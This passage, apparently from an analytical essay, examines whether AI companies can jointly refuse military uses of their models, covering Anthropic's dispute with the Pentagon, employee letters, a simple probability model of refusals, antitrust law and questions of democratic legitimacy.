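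The other suppliers were enough to replace Claude. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude and expected to finish that month, Michael told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude. Michael had negotiated against Anthropic, so he is not impartial, but nobody has reported that the military lost an important ability. Because of Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon spent about seven months migrating, and it kept using Claude in the meantime.

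### Employees and trade associations

Employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI tried to bring about a joint refusal. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget reported the letter in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

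More than 200 people had signed by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 had signed by March 10, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the early signatories worked at Google. According to The Decoder, more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

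In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief with the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. This was unusual because their employers stood to gain the work Anthropic was losing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute. But the campaign did not stop either company from signing.

Four of the companies' trade associations, including TechNet, a network of technology executives, also took Anthropic's side in court, but for a different reason. They objected to the penalty and did not ask anyone to refuse military work. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a finding about security. If it could do that, they wrote, technology firms would "rationally recalculate" whether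 government business was worth the risk. After the Pentagon won in September, 17 former US officials from both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

If the associations are right, some firms will leave the market without any coordination. That would not necessarily help those who want limits, because the firms most likely to leave are those that expect to disagree with the Pentagon. The remaining suppliers would be the most willing to accept its terms.

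### How many refusals it takes

A simple calculation shows why joint refusal is hard. Its probabilities are all assumptions chosen to show how the result changes, not estimates of how real companies behave.

Suppose five companies each make a model that is good enough for some military use, and each independently refuses to supply it with probability 0.8. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so a buyer still finds a supplier about 67 percent of the time. With eight companies, the buyer succeeds about 83 percent of the time. For the buyer to fail half the time, each company would have to refuse with probability 0.87 if there were five, or 0.92 if there were eight.

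| Scenario | Assumption | Buyer succeeds, five suppliers | Buyer succeeds, eight suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | Each refuses with probability 0.8 | 67% | 83% |
| Shared norm | Half the time a norm holds and all refuse; otherwise each refuses with probability 0.6 | 46% | 49% |
| State threats | Pressure lowers each company's probability of refusing to 0.5 | 97% | Over 99% |
| In-house model | Independent choices, but the state has a 30% chance of having an adequate model of its own | 77% | 88% |

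Company limits are most promising when the companies share a norm. Each company still refuses 80 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), but they now tend to refuse together. Adding suppliers does little to help the buyer, because none of them will sell while the norm holds.

Threats make joint refusal harder, and the state needs only one company to give in. The supply chain risk designation penalized Anthropic and also threatened every other supplier. Warren cites a press report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

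Even a norm of refusal that every supplier followed would have limits, because the Pentagon could build an in-house model from open-weight models, whose developers cannot refuse after release. Michael described the Pentagon's work with open-source providers as a new effort.

The assumed 0.8 is probably too high. All four companies that held the Pentagon's 2025 prototype contracts faced the demand for lawful-use terms, and only Anthropic refused. If each of five companies refused independently with probability 0.25, all five would refuse about once in a thousand cases. Four companies that were watching each other are too few to give a reliable probability, and a more shocking request might have met more resistance. But the Pentagon's demand already concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which people at several of these companies had publicly opposed.

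Drug companies' refusal to supply executions is a more encouraging precedent. By 2016, when Pfizer barred the use of its products in lethal injections, every approved American manufacturer of the drugs likely to be used had done the same. Ohio's governor has repeatedly postponed executions since 2019 because the drugs are hard to get. Other states bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, passed laws to hide their suppliers' names, or changed methods, as Alabama did when it used nitrogen gas in 2024. The refusals stopped executions in Ohio, which was hesitant, but mostly just delayed more determined states, and a military that believes its rivals are ahead is likely to be as determined as those states.

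### Mythos and the need for one supplier

The calculation treats all adequate models as interchangeable. When one is much better than the others at something a government badly needs, the government again depends on a single supplier.

In April 2026, within weeks of the designation, two sources told Axios that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organizations because it could carry out cyberattacks. One source said that others in the Pentagon were using it too. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the NSA was using the model for cyberattacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA, the US civilian cyberdefense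 agency, had also gained full access.

The state therefore needed a company it was describing in court as a security risk. This is the best evidence that a developer with a clear lead has bargaining power, but Anthropic did not win back its Pentagon contract or get the designation withdrawn. Its terms for defense work already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the NSA's reported use of Mythos did not test the two bans, as a refusal by Anthropic to supply it would have.

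The government also showed it could control the supply of AI models. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly because officials doubted Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. In June, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them, as DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026) reported. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The Commerce Department later restored access for certain trusted partners, according to GovConWire.

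A state can restrict who else a developer sells to, so a company that relies on foreign customers for much of its income would have to consider that before refusing to sell to the state. Governments also have a reason to avoid depending on one developer again. In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

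### Antitrust law

American antitrust law makes an explicit pact risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to sell to a particular buyer except on certain terms is a familiar example. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. The buyer was a government body, like the Pentagon, and the lawyers said they were protecting their clients' right to a proper defense. In 1978 the Court had rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

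AI companies would have better arguments than the lawyers did. They would be giving up income instead of demanding more, and the Court has protected boycotts with political aims, including a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. But those boycotters were customers, whereas the AI companies are competitors who would be agreeing on contract terms. A judge would probably weigh the pact's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically, and the outcome is uncertain. The Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, is part of the same executive branch as the Pentagon.

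The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government approve agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust claims, but an administration is unlikely to approve an agreement to refuse its own requests.

Companies can reach a similar result with less legal risk. Each may refuse on its own, even if it knows the others are refusing. Drug companies did not need a pact to keep their products out of executions. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a law that binds all of them. The employees' letter was speech by individuals, but if executives had responded by promising each other to refuse, they could have formed an illegal agreement. The law therefore allows companies to share a norm but discourages the mutual commitments that would make it dependable.

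### Who should decide

Joint refusal would raise a question of legitimacy even if it were practical and legal. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, Eastman (2026) interprets the September ruling as confirming that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

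The more general argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. A supplier's power to refuse can also be used for bad reasons. In 2022, Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's satellite internet to occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people admired the decision and others were appalled, but nobody had elected Musk to make it. SpaceX is now one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks.

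The argument against company limits gets stronger as refusal becomes more effective, which is a problem for supporters of those limits. When one company refuses, the government still makes the decision, because it can buy from another. But if every capable company refused, a handful of executives would be setting national policy.

The best reply is that an election gives a government authority over its own forces, but no general right to any company's product. Even Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The Pentagon was also asking to change Anthropic's limits after agreeing to them in earlier contracts.

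A second difficulty for the Pentagon is that government lawyers, rather than voters, usually decide what counts as lawful, often in secret. Warren complained that the Pentagon had not given Congress the terms of its AI contracts despite earlier requests. The Pentagon can fairly answer that this is a reason for more oversight by Congress and gives Anthropic no authority. Its argument seems right about a supplier that wants to approve particular operations after a sale, but wrong about one that declines to sell for a stated purpose.

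Anthropic's own argument depends less on politics. It says it may decline to supply its models for tasks they cannot do safely, and it knows more than any customer about how its models fail. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to certify a bridge for heavier trucks does not take over the highway department's job. This is persuasive on autonomous weapons, since Anthropic was describing the limits of its own product.

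The best reply is that the Pentagon tests models itself and knows what a commander would use without them. An unreliable model might still be better than an exhausted operator. The Pentagon also bears the consequences of a failure, though so do civilians near the target, who have no say in the contract. A supplier can warn the customer and let it decide, as manufacturers often do.

Anthropic's expertise matters less for surveillance. Claude would probably be quite good at combining Americans' purchased records, and the company's main objection was that the law had not caught up. Many people would agree, but that is a political judgment, and AI developers' technical knowledge gives them no special standing to make it for the country. Anthropic can still decline to take part, as any seller can.

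Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide. Warren points out that no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Tillipman studies how contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly replace laws and regulations in setting the rules for military AI. Unlike a contract, a statute would bind the military whatever software it used, and elected representatives would have voted for it in public.

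Critics can reply that Congress is slow and may never act. In August, lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, but their own annual defense bill was still unfinished months later. Congress could also vote to permit the uses that Anthropic refused. Someone who cares about legitimacy should regard that result as fair even if they opposed it, and a company could still decline to help. The delay is the more serious problem, and a good reason for companies to keep their own limits until there is a law.

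Those interim limits are fragile as long as suppliers risk exclusion for insisting on them. Congress could fix this without endorsing any company's views by amending the 2018 supply chain law so that openly refusing a contract term does not count as manipulating a product. Suppliers could still refuse contract terms, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

Neither an American statute nor a refusal by American companies would limit what Chinese developers supply to the People's Liberation Army. Chinese developers have much less freedom to refuse than American companies do, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work.
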